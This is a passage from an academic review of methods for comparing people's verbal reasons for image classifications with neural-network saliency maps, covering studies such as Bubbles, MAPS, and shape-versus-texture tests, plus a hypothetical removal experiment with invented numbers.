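4. Classifiers that use the same features have the same strategy, and classifiers that use different features have different strategies.

A researcher needs the same assumptions to conclude from a mismatch between the two records that people and models classify images differently. Experiments on self-report and tests of saliency maps cast doubt on the first two assumptions in many cases. But the inference can fail even if people know exactly how they chose a label and the saliency map passes every test.

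### Reasons and causes

Someone who asks "Why is this a zebra?" may want to know what caused a person or model to choose the label, or what makes the label correct. The philosopher Buckner (2021) calls the first a matter of explanatory rationality and the second a matter of justificatory rationality. A good answer to either question may not answer the other.

A participant who recognised the zebra by its outline could therefore honestly answer "it has stripes" to justify calling it a zebra. The first premise would be false, even though the participant was not mistaken about their own thinking. A saliency map, by contrast, is meant to show only what caused the classification.

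Justifications can also match when the decisions behind them differ. Buckner describes a system by Upol Ehsan and colleagues that collected the reasons people gave aloud while playing the video game Frogger. The system learned to attach similar reasons to a network's moves in the same game. Users found these reasons more satisfying than explanations closer to the causes, even though the reasons had no direct causal link to the network's moves. The network would have seemed to think like a human player no matter how it chose its moves.

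### Where and what

Now suppose the participant did use the stripes and the network's answer does depend on the flank. The curve of the back and the texture of the coat are in the same place as the stripes, so the map is consistent with the network using any of the three. *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) criticise heatmaps for showing where a network finds something but not what it finds.

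*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of heatmaps for different bird species, which look almost identical because they usually highlight the head or upper body. A birder might name a red cap for one species and a curved bill for another, and the same bright patch on the head would appear to confirm both.

Researchers often guess what in a highlighted region a network responded to. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) reports that a convolutional network trained to find Hercules on coins tended to focus on a spot around the figures' legs. The paper infers that his legs "must have a somewhat distinctive appearance". That may be true, but the network could also have responded to an object beside the legs, such as a club. The paper found few obvious patterns to interpret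 for a vision transformer, because the bright regions were so diffuse and variable.

Concept methods try to identify what a network responds to, which saliency maps leave out. They look for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and show example image patches for each one. The method in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* reduces the activity for up to 60 images to six concepts. In a test of how useful such explanations are to people, *CRAFT* improved significantly on earlier methods in two of three scenarios. But a person still has to name each concept, which means guessing from the patches instead of from the map. Someone might label a group of patches from zebra flanks "stripes" when the network is responding to high contrast.

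### Reasons that point to no region

Ten of the twelve sample answers tabulated in Kabgere's study list familiarity or guessing as a strategy, and neither has a location in a picture.

A network may likewise respond to how closely a picture resembles its training examples, but a saliency method will still spread that response over the pixels. The map will have a brightest spot even if no single part of the picture was decisive.

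Other reasons depend on knowledge that is not in the picture. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, reviews evidence that people group things by rules, theories and uses as well as by appearance. For example, they may define a hunting dog as one that points or retrieves, and a pet as a tame animal that lives in the home. Someone who labels a picture "pet" because the animal is on a sofa is using the sofa as evidence that the animal lives in a home. A saliency map that highlighted the sofa would match the location this person cited, but it would not show whether the network had learned anything like the rule that pets live in homes.

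### Absent features

A participant might call an animal an ape rather than a monkey because "it has no tail", but the picture has no tail pixels for a heatmap to highlight.

Networks use absences too, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show. By their definition, a unit $z$ in a network encodes the absence of a feature if adding that feature to the picture lowers the unit's activity:

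$$z(\text{picture with the feature}) < z(\text{picture without it}).$$

A unit's response can depend on the absence of a feature if the unit has a negative connection from a detector of that feature and some other source of positive activity. For example, a unit for "Irish setter" could respond to a setter's snout and be suppressed by the snouts of other breeds. An ordinary saliency map for a picture of a setter would show the setter's snout but not the absence of the other breeds' snouts.

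To find out how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each unit in the final layer of several ImageNet networks and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In one network, VGG19, the average activity was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because the unit responded to it least. The small drop with random patches makes it unlikely that the larger drop came merely from pasting something into the picture.

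In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch. The networks learned to classify a lesion as benign if the photograph contained a patch and as malignant otherwise. A common correction penalises the network during training if its saliency map for the correct class highlights the patch. The team added a second penalty, on the map for "malignant" in photographs of benign lesions.

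| Training | Average accuracy without patches | Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the usual map | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Both penalties | 0.81 | 0.43 |

After the usual correction, the map for "benign" hardly highlighted the patch, but adding a patch to a picture of a malignant lesion still usually changed the answer. The network was using the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. With both penalties, the network did as well on pictures without patches as one trained on unbiased data. Some of the dependence remained, however, because it recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43 percent with one.

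The second penalty uses what Hesse and colleagues call a non-target attribution, which is a map for one class computed on a picture of another. To check whether a network also relies on the absence of a tail to identify an ape, a researcher would compute the map for "ape" on a picture of a monkey and look for negative scores on the monkey's tail. Standard Grad-CAM could not show these scores because it sets negative values to zero.

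### Contrasts and levels of detail

Hesse and colleagues noticed that units important for one dog breed were often suppressed by features of similar breeds. People's explanations also tend to rule out close alternatives. A person who is asked why a picture shows a wolf will probably explain why it is not a dog rather than mention that it has four legs.

An ordinary map can miss the contrast. For example, suppose a network's class scores are sums of what each region contributes.

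| Region | Contribution to "wolf" | Contribution to "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and legs | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Muzzle | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The map for "wolf" is brightest on the body and legs. But the softmax function makes the ratio of the two probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{P(\text{wolf})}{P(\text{dog})} = e^{5.3-3.6} = e^{1.7} \approx 5.5.$$

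The muzzle and the snow account for 1.6 of the 1.7 points that separate the classes. A participant who says "the long muzzle" would seem to disagree with the map for "wolf", although the muzzle is the network's best evidence against "dog".

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues sort saliency explanations by the question they answer. They distinguish explanations of a label on its own (pointwise) from explanations of one label as opposed to another (contrastive). They also sort explanations by level of detail, which can be a single class or a group of classes.

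| | Pointwise | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Why husky? | Why husky and not shih-tzu? |
| Group | Why dog? | Why car and not truck? |

Questions can also mix the levels, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?" Fur texture may be a good explanation of why the picture shows a husky and not a shih-tzu, but useless for explaining why it shows a dog and not a cat.

A person's reason and a saliency map are hard to compare when they explain labels at different levels of detail, even if both labels are right and nobody asks for a contrast. Mueller points out that the standard ImageNet labels include more than 100 types of dog but no plain "dog". A person who sees a husky will usually just say "dog" and explain that label, while the network has to choose a breed and its map explains the breed.

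Elisha and colleagues also propose a deletion test for each type of question. For two classes, they take a map of what favours a rival class $B$ over the predicted class $A$ and black out its brightest regions in steps of 10 percent. The score is the area under the curve of

$$f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha),$$

where $f$ is the probability of a class and $x_\alpha$ is the picture with a share $\alpha$ of its pixels removed. If the map has found the evidence for $B$, removing it should leave $A$ well ahead. On ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, a version of Grad-CAM adapted to contrasts scored 22.64, and the best method, which combines information from several layers, scored 25.07.

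Scores on the group-level tests were mostly higher, and Elisha and colleagues infer that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The comparison is doubtful because each test averages over a different set of classes and so has its own scale. The taxonomy is useful even without that result, because researchers can use it to ensure that they ask the person and the network the same question.

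Even then, people and programs may form the contrast differently. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to explain a network's errors on handwritten digits and simple drawings by changing the picture so that it would belong to another class. A standard algorithm finds the smallest change that alters the network's classification. People made larger changes that brought the picture closer to a typical member of the other class. A person asked "Why a wolf and not a dog?" may therefore be thinking of a typical dog, while the algorithm finds the picture closest to the original that the network would classify as a dog.

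### Same features, different strategies

Two classifiers can use the same features and combine them in different ways. Imagine one network that answers "airplane" only if it detects both wings and sky, and another that needs only one of them. RISE, which hides random parts of a picture, would give these outputs if each region is either fully visible or fully hidden:

| Visible regions | Network that needs both | Network that needs either |
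|---|---|---|
| Wings and sky | 1 | 1 |
| Wings only | 0 | 1 |
| Sky only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The RISE score of a region is the network's average output when that region is visible. One network might output 1 for "airplane" only when both the wings and the sky are visible, while another does so when either is visible, and both output 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of visible and hidden wings and sky are equally common, the wings and the sky each score 0.5 for the first network, and irrelevant regions score 0.25. For the second network, the scores are 1 and 0.75. Rescaling each map to run from dark to bright makes the two maps identical, even though the first network would miss an airplane in a hangar and the second would classify an empty sky as an airplane.

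A person's explanation and a heatmap can also pick out the same part of an image when the person and the network used different information. Buckner discusses experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which suggest that networks use fine patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice. If such a pattern lay on the wings, the heatmap would match the reason "wings", although no person could have used the pattern.

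If a person's explanation and a saliency map identify different features, this shows that the person and the network used different strategies only if both lists of features are complete. Both may use an airplane's wings and tail, for example, even if the person mentions only the wings and the heatmap peaks on the tail.

### How people read a saliency map

Many papers compare maps with human reasons by eye. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people who do this at first expect a network to choose the label they would choose themselves. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to explain each possible label. The more it resembles their own map for a label, the more strongly they believe that the network chose that label.

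As a formula, the belief that the network chose class $c$ after seeing map $e$ for picture $x$ is

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)\big)\big].$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the belief before seeing the map, $e_c$ is the map the person would have drawn for class $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly a poor match counts against a class.

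For example, a person might think there is a 70 percent chance that the network called a picture "airplane" and a 30 percent chance that it said "bird". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the person's own map for "airplane" and 0.6 to their map for "bird". If $\lambda$ is 4, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "bird" over "airplane" by $e^{4 \times (0.6 - 0.3)} = 3.3$. The person's belief that the network said "bird" rises from 30 to 59 percent.

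To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 pictures. A ResNet-50 had classified 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels the network had given. One group of 41 saw only the pictures, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants drew around the regions they considered important for each label, and the averaged drawings served as the maps $e_c$.

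Without saliency maps, people guessed that the network would choose the correct label in 73 percent of trials, so they greatly overestimated its accuracy. The maps improved their guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and made them about 3 points worse when it was right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people guessed worse with the map than without it. The theory's predictions for individual pictures had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses.

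That correlation is partly due to what people believed before they saw a map, which the theory takes from the first group's answers. In a stricter comparison, the full theory predicted the guesses significantly better than a model that uses only those earlier beliefs. A weakness of the drawings is that the instructions differed by label. People were told to enclose the object for the correct label and the regions that "the robot attended to" for the other, so some of the difference between the two sets of drawings may come from the instructions.

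If the theory is right, a researcher who judges by eye that a heatmap fits the reason "looks like wings" has compared the heatmap with their own idea of how to recognise an airplane. The participant probably shares that idea, so the agreement is largely between the researcher and the participant. Kabgere makes this kind of comparison in describing the bright areas on the airplane as "regions expected for airplane recognition". For the deer that the network called an airplane, Kabgere describes the highlighted shapes as airplane-like, but knowing the network's answer may have made them look so. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing a numerical measure in advance, or by having raters match maps to reasons without knowing the network's label.

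### The double-standard objection

Some philosophers would object that such criticism asks too much of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They are writing about the regulation of decision software, but Buckner makes a similar argument about comparisons between networks and minds, and calls the habit of measuring machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought "anthropofabulation".

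One of Buckner's examples is activity maximisation, a method that alters a picture until it excites one unit of a network as strongly as possible. It produced strange hybrids such as "pig-snails" when applied to networks, and similarly strange pictures when researchers applied it to neurons in a living monkey. People had taken the hybrids as a sign that networks see the world in an alien way because they were comparing the method's output with their own introspection.

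Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people meaningless images that networks had given labels such as object names. People guessed the labels with high accuracy when they had to choose from a list, as the networks do. In ordinary life, a person would say that such an image shows nothing. Some apparent differences in strategy therefore come from giving people and networks different tasks.

The objection is a good reason not to attribute every disagreement between a stated reason and a map to the network, since the stated reason may be less faithful than the map. But it does not make the comparison more reliable, because if people are as opaque as networks, both records are doubtful and a mismatch is even harder to interpret.

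In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but replies that their hidden processes are stable and much the same in everyone, whereas those of AI systems vary and change quickly. Hill is concerned with the danger of unpredictable decisions. Applied to image labels, the argument would mean that findings about some people extend to others more safely than findings about one network extend to another. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that different kinds of network made equally good predictions but had different heatmaps, which fits the claim about networks. Hill gives no measurements to support the claim about people, and people can cite different features, such as wings or blue sky, for the same airplane.

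### Agreement between imperfect records

Psychologists routinely work with imperfect measures, and Fresz and colleagues borrowed their methods to test saliency metrics. Two poor measures can still support a conclusion if they agree and their errors are unrelated. Let $v_p$ be the correlation between people's stated reasons and their real strategies, and $v_n$ the correlation between the maps and the network's strategies. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two records is

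$$r_{\text{observed}} = v_p\, v_n\, r_{\text{true}},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the strategies themselves. With $v_p = 0.6$ and $v_n = 0.7$, identical strategies would produce an observed correlation of only 0.42. A modest score is therefore compatible with complete agreement underneath.

The errors in verbal explanations and saliency maps are probably not independent. People tend to name large, visible parts of an object, and many saliency methods highlight those parts regardless of what the network has learned. If stated reasons and maps each correlate 0.6 with the position of such parts, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate 0.36 with each other even if people and the network use entirely different strategies to classify the images.

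An agreement is stronger evidence of a shared strategy if it would have been unlikely had the strategies differed. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an article in which Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticise research on networks as models of the mind on similar grounds. Networks recognise objects about as well as people do, but Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence that networks do it in a similar way remarkably weak. They call for severe tests, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail.

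Suppose that a person and a network with the same strategy would agree on an airplane's wings 90 percent of the time, and that a pair with different strategies would do so 80 percent of the time. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, seeing the agreement raises the probability of a shared strategy from 50 to only 53 percent:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} = 0.53.$$

Now suppose that a participant says "the small print in the corner gave it away" and the heatmap is bright in that corner. If this agreement would occur 40 percent of the time with a shared strategy and 2 percent of the time without one, the probability of a shared strategy rises to 95 percent. Researchers who use only clear pictures of airplanes will mostly find agreements like the one on the wings, which would probably have occurred even without a shared strategy.

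## Tests that change the image or predict the next answer

Suppose a participant labels a photograph "airplane" and types "looks like wings", while a network's heatmap for the same photograph is brightest on the tail. Both the typed explanation and the heatmap lead to predictions about how an altered version of the photograph will be labeled, and either prediction can be wrong. If the wings led the participant to the label, people who classify the same way should make more mistakes when a researcher covers the wings. If the network needed the tail, covering the tail should change its answer.

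Researchers who test these predictions don't have to score how closely a sentence resembles a heatmap. However, most such experiments give results for groups rather than individual participants, because a person who has already seen a picture can't see it afresh.

### Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a way to find the parts of a picture that people need:

1. Cover the picture except for a few small, soft-edged holes at random positions.
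2. Ask a person to classify what is visible, and record whether the answer is right.
3. Repeat this many times with new positions, using enough holes to keep the person right about three quarters of the time.
4. For each pixel, work out how often the person was right when that pixel was visible.

If $M_i(\lambda)$ is how visible pixel $\lambda$ was on trial $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the last step is

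$$B(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, M_i(\lambda)}{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)}.$$

For example, if a hole showed the wing tip on 200 trials and the person was right on 170 of them, the wing tip scores 0.85. That is above the average of 0.75, so seeing the wing tip probably helped.

RISE uses almost the same calculation, with the network's class score in place of the right or wrong answer. Bubbles and RISE maps are therefore about as close as researchers can get to making the same measurement on a person and a network. Gosselin and Schyns also found that people used different parts of the same faces to judge identity, gender and expression. A Bubbles map therefore describes how people do a particular task with a picture, and a different task would need a new map.

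The method needs a great many trials. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with it in *MAPS*. They made 50 masked versions of each of 40 photographs, with 20 holes in each mask, and collected about 36,000 answers. They then combined the masks into one map per photograph and collected roughly 10,000 more answers to pictures that showed only the top-ranked parts. They also mention that random holes may sample features in isolation and miss combinations. For example, someone who needs to see a wing and a tail in the right positions gets little help from a hole that shows only one of them.

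### Image-level consistency

In the MAPS (Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies) experiments, viewers saw a photograph of one of ten kinds of object for 100 milliseconds. They then chose between a picture of the right object and a picture of a wrong one, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

High accuracy on a masked photograph shows that the visible part is enough for recognition, but people may normally use other parts. Muzellec and colleagues therefore also measured image-level consistency, the correlation across photographs between accuracy on the masked version and accuracy on the original. For example, if people often miss a bird among branches but never miss one against the sky, a mask that keeps what they use should leave the first bird hard to recognize and the second easy.

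| What people saw | Accuracy | Consistency with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| The object without its background | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| The regions that Bubbles ranked highest | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that Bubbles accounts for people's strategies better than the object's outline does. But the two conditions probably differed in how much was visible. They report figures of 91 percent of pixels for the isolated objects and 80 percent for Bubbles, yet describe the isolated objects as having very few pixels. If these are the shares of pixels hidden, the Bubbles pictures showed about twice as much of each photograph.

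The low consistency of the isolated objects has other possible causes. People identified them with an accuracy of 0.93, so they recognised most of them nearly every time, which leaves little variation to correlate. A photograph may also be hard because the object blends into its background. Cutting the object out removes that difficulty, so the pattern of errors changes even if people recognise the object by the same features in both versions. Finally, a correlation over 40 photographs normally has a standard error above 0.1, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.56 is less certain than the paper's standard errors of 0.04 suggest.

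### Turning saliency maps into masked photographs

MAPS uses a saliency map instead of the thousands of trials that Bubbles needs. The researcher computes a network's map for a photograph, keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, and shows the masked photograph to people or another network. Muzellec and colleagues call these explanation-masked images.

They first had to choose among 11 networks and 12 saliency methods, which did not include Grad-CAM or RISE. To find out how much the choice of method matters, they measured the distance between pairs of maps of the same photograph,

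$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two maps' values at pixel $i$. Maps from different methods on one network were much further apart than maps from one method on separately trained copies of the network. A researcher who compares people's reasons with a single map has therefore already made a choice that affects the result more than retraining the network would.

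Muzellec and colleagues then tested their approach on networks alone, because researchers can compute both networks' maps and check the test's result against them. They treated one network as the target and did not let the test use its inner workings. They chose as a reference the network whose accuracy across photographs was most similar to the target's. For ResNet-50 this was VGG19, with a correlation of 0.74. Both networks classified masked photographs made from the reference's maps. If a method gives the two networks similar maps, they should also do poorly on the same masked photographs.

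In most of the networks, the saliency methods that gave more similar maps also gave more similar answers. For ResNet-50, the correlation across methods was 0.70. These figures are somewhat inflated because Muzellec and colleagues report the best correlation among several cutoffs for how many pixels to keep. The methods also differed little. The average correlation between the two networks' answers ranged from 0.66 for the worst method, Deconvolution, to 0.73 for the best, Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a photograph.

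Saliency maps can be similar across networks without being faithful to any of them. An edge detector would produce the same outline for every network, so its maps would count as perfectly similar in this test while explaining none of the networks. Researchers who use MAPS therefore still need a randomisation check. They could also include an edge detector as a thirteenth method and see how high it ranks.

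### MAPS with people and macaques

For the experiment with people, Muzellec and colleagues used ConvNeXt, the one of their networks whose pattern of accuracy was most similar to people's. Fifty-six participants classified masked versions of the 40 photographs from the Bubbles experiment. The researchers had not used these photographs to choose the network or the saliency method.

People shown MAPS pictures with only 5 percent of the pixels visible chose the right object 84 percent of the time. They were more accurate than with Bubbles pictures across the levels tested. Their consistency with the originals never fell below 0.40 and tended to be higher than with Bubbles, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). MAPS therefore did about as well as Bubbles with far fewer trials.

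Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether a network could replace human participants. ConvNeXt's accuracy on the masked photographs predicted people's accuracy on the originals about as well as the Bubbles data did. They also report that maps from the best saliency method predicted people significantly better than maps from the worst, with t(5) = 1.888 and p = 0.009. That p value doesn't match the t value, which gives a p of about 0.06 in a one-sided test and 0.12 in a two-sided test, so this comparison is weaker than it looks.

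The team repeated the comparison with two macaques that did the same task. The network most similar to the monkeys was a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Here the best saliency method did predict the animals' accuracy better than the worst method did (p = 0.019). It also better predicted how well a simple decoder could identify the object from recordings of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects (p = 0.017). The monkeys and people found similar photographs difficult (correlation 0.79).

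A network that predicts neurons does not necessarily work as the brain does. InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (November 2026) described a later study led by Kohitij Kar, who also worked on MAPS. Kar's team reversed the usual test by using recorded neurons to predict the networks' units. Networks predicted neurons fairly well, but neurons predicted many of the networks' units much less well. Comparisons between brains did not show this imbalance. A network can therefore contain everything needed to imitate the neurons and also use features that the brain lacks.

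A network can make errors similar to people's without using the same strategy. Among the 11 networks in MAPS, the more accurate ones had patterns of accuracy closer to people's (a correlation of 0.90), whereas Fel and colleagues found that the most accurate networks agreed less with people's click maps. Both results can be right, because a tiny, half-hidden dog is difficult for almost any classifier, whichever part of the dog it uses.

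Participants in these experiments didn't explain their labels, so MAPS tests saliency maps but not stated reasons. Researchers could extend it to verbal explanations by showing only the region that participants name, for example the wings. If a picture of just the wings reproduces people's errors on the original images better than the same number of pixels from the network's map, the stated reason describes what people use better than the map does.

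### Picture segments for people and a network

When a saliency map and a person's markings differ, the network may be using unsuitable areas, the saliency method may misrepresent what the network uses, or people may be wrong about which areas matter. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, point out that comparing the map with the markings cannot distinguish these possibilities. They therefore had people and a ResNet classify the same picture segments.

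Müller and colleagues created segments that showed only the most important area of a photograph. They identified this area using four sources: people's gaze while classifying, people's drawings around the relevant area, Grad-CAM, and XRAI, a saliency method that highlights connected regions. The photographs showed single objects, indoor scenes or landscapes. They measured people's errors and reaction times in two experiments and collected ratings in a third.

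People and the ResNet had largely similar results with the two saliency methods. Grad-CAM segments were easy to classify for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, and XRAI segments showed the reverse pattern. In the earlier study from Müller's group, however, Grad-CAM's overlap with people's gaze and drawings was highest for objects and close to chance for landscapes. Overlap with people's markings is therefore a poor guide to whether a region is enough for recognition. For example, people can sometimes recognise a desert from a patch of sand that nobody marked, yet struggle to recognise a lighthouse from a fragment that lies entirely inside people's drawings.

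The participants and the network differed sharply on the segments that came from people. A region can therefore help one classifier but not the other, which a similarity score would not show. Part of the difference may arise because the network had learned from whole photographs rather than cut-out segments.

Müller and colleagues also review older experiments whose results seem to conflict. In one by Zhang and colleagues (2019), people ranked 50 segments of a scene by relevance. New viewers then saw the segments one after another, either in this order or in an order taken from a network. They needed fewer segments to recognise the scene with the network's order. The people who ranked the segments had put the main object first and neglected the surroundings, which viewers rely on to recognise a scene. Typed reasons probably have the same weakness, because the main object is also the easiest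 thing to name.

Experiments with gaze gave a different result. Rong and colleagues (2021) recorded eye movements while people told apart similar bird species. A network reached high accuracy with a smaller part of the picture when the researchers chose that part using people's gaze rather than a saliency map. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that gaze maps were more faithful to a network than the maps from four saliency methods. If so, a network may depend on the parts people look at even when its heatmap highlights something else, and a mismatch between people's verbal explanations and the heatmap would be due to an error in the heatmap.

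### Changing shape and texture

Covering a region removes both its shape and its texture, so it cannot show which one mattered. To test Kabgere's conclusion, a researcher has to change one and keep the other the same.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional networks on altered object shapes. When they disrupted the overall shape but preserved local features, people's accuracy fell to 28 percent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the contours locally but kept the overall shape, the networks stopped classifying correctly, while people had no difficulty. The results therefore can't be explained by one change simply being more damaging than the other. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks used local edges but had no access to global shape.

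Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, distorted pictures in several ways, such as by shuffling their parts. The networks did better than people on some distortions and worse on others. A researcher who had used only one distortion could have concluded that networks cope better with damaged pictures, or that people do, depending on which one they chose.

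In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal iScience. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced people's pattern of success across all the conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

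In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether 50 people and 1,038 networks could put broken outlines together. They used pictures from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, starting with highly fragmented ones. In an earlier paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist and colleagues reported that most of more than 1,000 networks barely did better than chance, and that only networks trained on billions of pictures came close to people.

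Training can narrow the gap between networks and people. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes networks that did best after extra training on the kinds of contour that people recognise most easily. This training let them handle a wide range of curves, as people can, and training on other curves did not make them as flexible. If a study finds that networks ignore global shape, the result may therefore not hold for networks trained differently.

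A network that fails to recognise silhouettes may still use shape in ordinary photographs, because silhouettes are as unfamiliar to most networks as pictures with holes in them. *When Models See Wholes* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures that show different objects but consist of exactly the same patches in different positions. A network that only registers which patches are present cannot tell the two pictures apart, however well it recognises each patch.

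Another approach gives an object the texture of a different one, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five leading networks named the object that matched the shape on 35 percent of trials and the one that matched the texture on 27 percent. Texture bias is the share of texture answers among these:

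$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.35} = 0.44.$$

The researchers told people whether to identify the shape or the texture, and people identified 87 percent of the shapes and 56 percent of the textures. These percentages measure what people can recognise, not which cue they prefer. Putting them into the same formula gives 0.39, which would misleadingly make people look almost as biased towards texture as the networks. A fair comparison of preferences would give people the networks' task, a single free choice of label.

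### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation captures a classifier's strategy, someone who has studied the explanation should be able to predict the classifier's answers to new pictures. Testing this doesn't require covering or distorting the pictures.

Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave people saliency maps and asked them to predict a network's answers to new images. The maps helped participants notice some features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers.

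Colin and colleagues (2022) trained their participants first, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants saw pictures together with a network's answers and saliency maps, then predicted the network's answers to new pictures without maps. A control group had the same training without any maps. The usefulness of a method is the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}.$$

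If participants predict 70 percent of the answers after seeing maps and 56 percent otherwise, the ratio of the two is 1.25. According to Müller and colleagues' summary of the results, the maps helped people detect a network's bias and infer its visual strategy, but not understand when it would fail. A map probably helps most when the network relies on one thing in a fixed place, such as the background behind the animal. When a network confuses two objects that both appear in the highlighted region, knowing the region isn't enough.

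Later studies have not found saliency maps to be much more useful for predicting a model's answers. Participants in Kares and colleagues' experiment still made many wrong predictions, and even the concept explanations in *CRAFT* did not help people in Colin and colleagues' scenario about failures.

Researchers could test stated reasons in the same way. Readers would see twenty pictures with one participant's labels, and half of the readers would also see the participant's reasons. All of them would then predict the participant's labels for new pictures. This test is harder than Qi and colleagues' measure of diagnosticity because readers have to apply the reasons to new pictures.

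A person's answers are easier to predict than a network's in one respect, because readers can give the label they would choose themselves. On clear photographs, they would be right almost every time, with or without the person's reasons. The test therefore needs new pictures that people label differently, such as blurred shapes that could be birds or airplanes. If reading "I look for a tail" helps readers predict which shapes a participant will call airplanes, the reason contains information about the participant's strategy beyond general knowledge.

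### A removal experiment

An experiment based on the airplane example can test a stated reason and a saliency map together. Ding and colleagues edited pictures to check the reasons vision-language models gave, and the same idea works for a person and a network. All numbers in this subsection are invented.

A researcher picks 40 photographs of airplanes for which most participants named the wings while a network's heatmap highlighted the tail. The researcher makes three altered versions of each photograph, placing a patch of the same size and shape over the wings, the tail, or the middle of the body, which participants had not named and the heatmap had not highlighted. Each new participant sees only one version of each photograph, for 100 milliseconds, and chooses from ten labels. The network classifies every version using the same ten labels.

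| Version | People answering "airplane" | Network answering "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Body covered (control) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wings covered (named by people) | 0.66 | 0.875 |
| Tail covered (marked by the map) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The control shows how much harm any patch on the airplane does. The effect of a part $r$ is the additional harm,

$$E_r = p_{\text{control}} - p_r,$$

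where $p$ is the share of correct answers. For people, the wings have an effect of 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24 and the tail an effect of 0.02. For the network, the effects are 0.025 for the wings and 0.40 for the tail. In this case the stated reason and the map were both right, and the mismatch between them reflects a real difference in what people and the network need.

Other results would lead to other conclusions. Each row of the next table is a possible result, and the result for people can differ from the result for the network.

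| Parts whose removal has an effect | If people show this result | If the network shows this result |
|---|---|---|
| Wings only | The reason named what people need | The map marked a part the network can do without and missed one it needs |
| Tail only | People need a part they did not name and can do without the one they named | The map marked what the network needs |
| Both | The reason was right but incomplete | The map was right but incomplete |
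| Neither | People use something else, or one part can replace the other | The network uses something else, or one part can replace the other |

If people and the network both fall into the "tail only" row, they depend on the same part, and the stated reason caused the mismatch between the words and the map. If both fall into the "wings only" row, the map caused it. When covering either part alone has no effect, the researcher can cover both at once. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.89 with either part covered but falls to 0.55 with both covered, while two control patches leave it at 0.86. Then each part can substitute for the other.

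So far the experiment tests whether wings matter to people in general. Almost anyone could guess that they do, so a correct reason would not pass Nisbett and Wilson's test. To test for self-knowledge, the researcher can first collect participants' reasons for classifying other airplane photographs, then group the participants by the part they usually name. The table shows the effect of covering each part, compared with a control patch.

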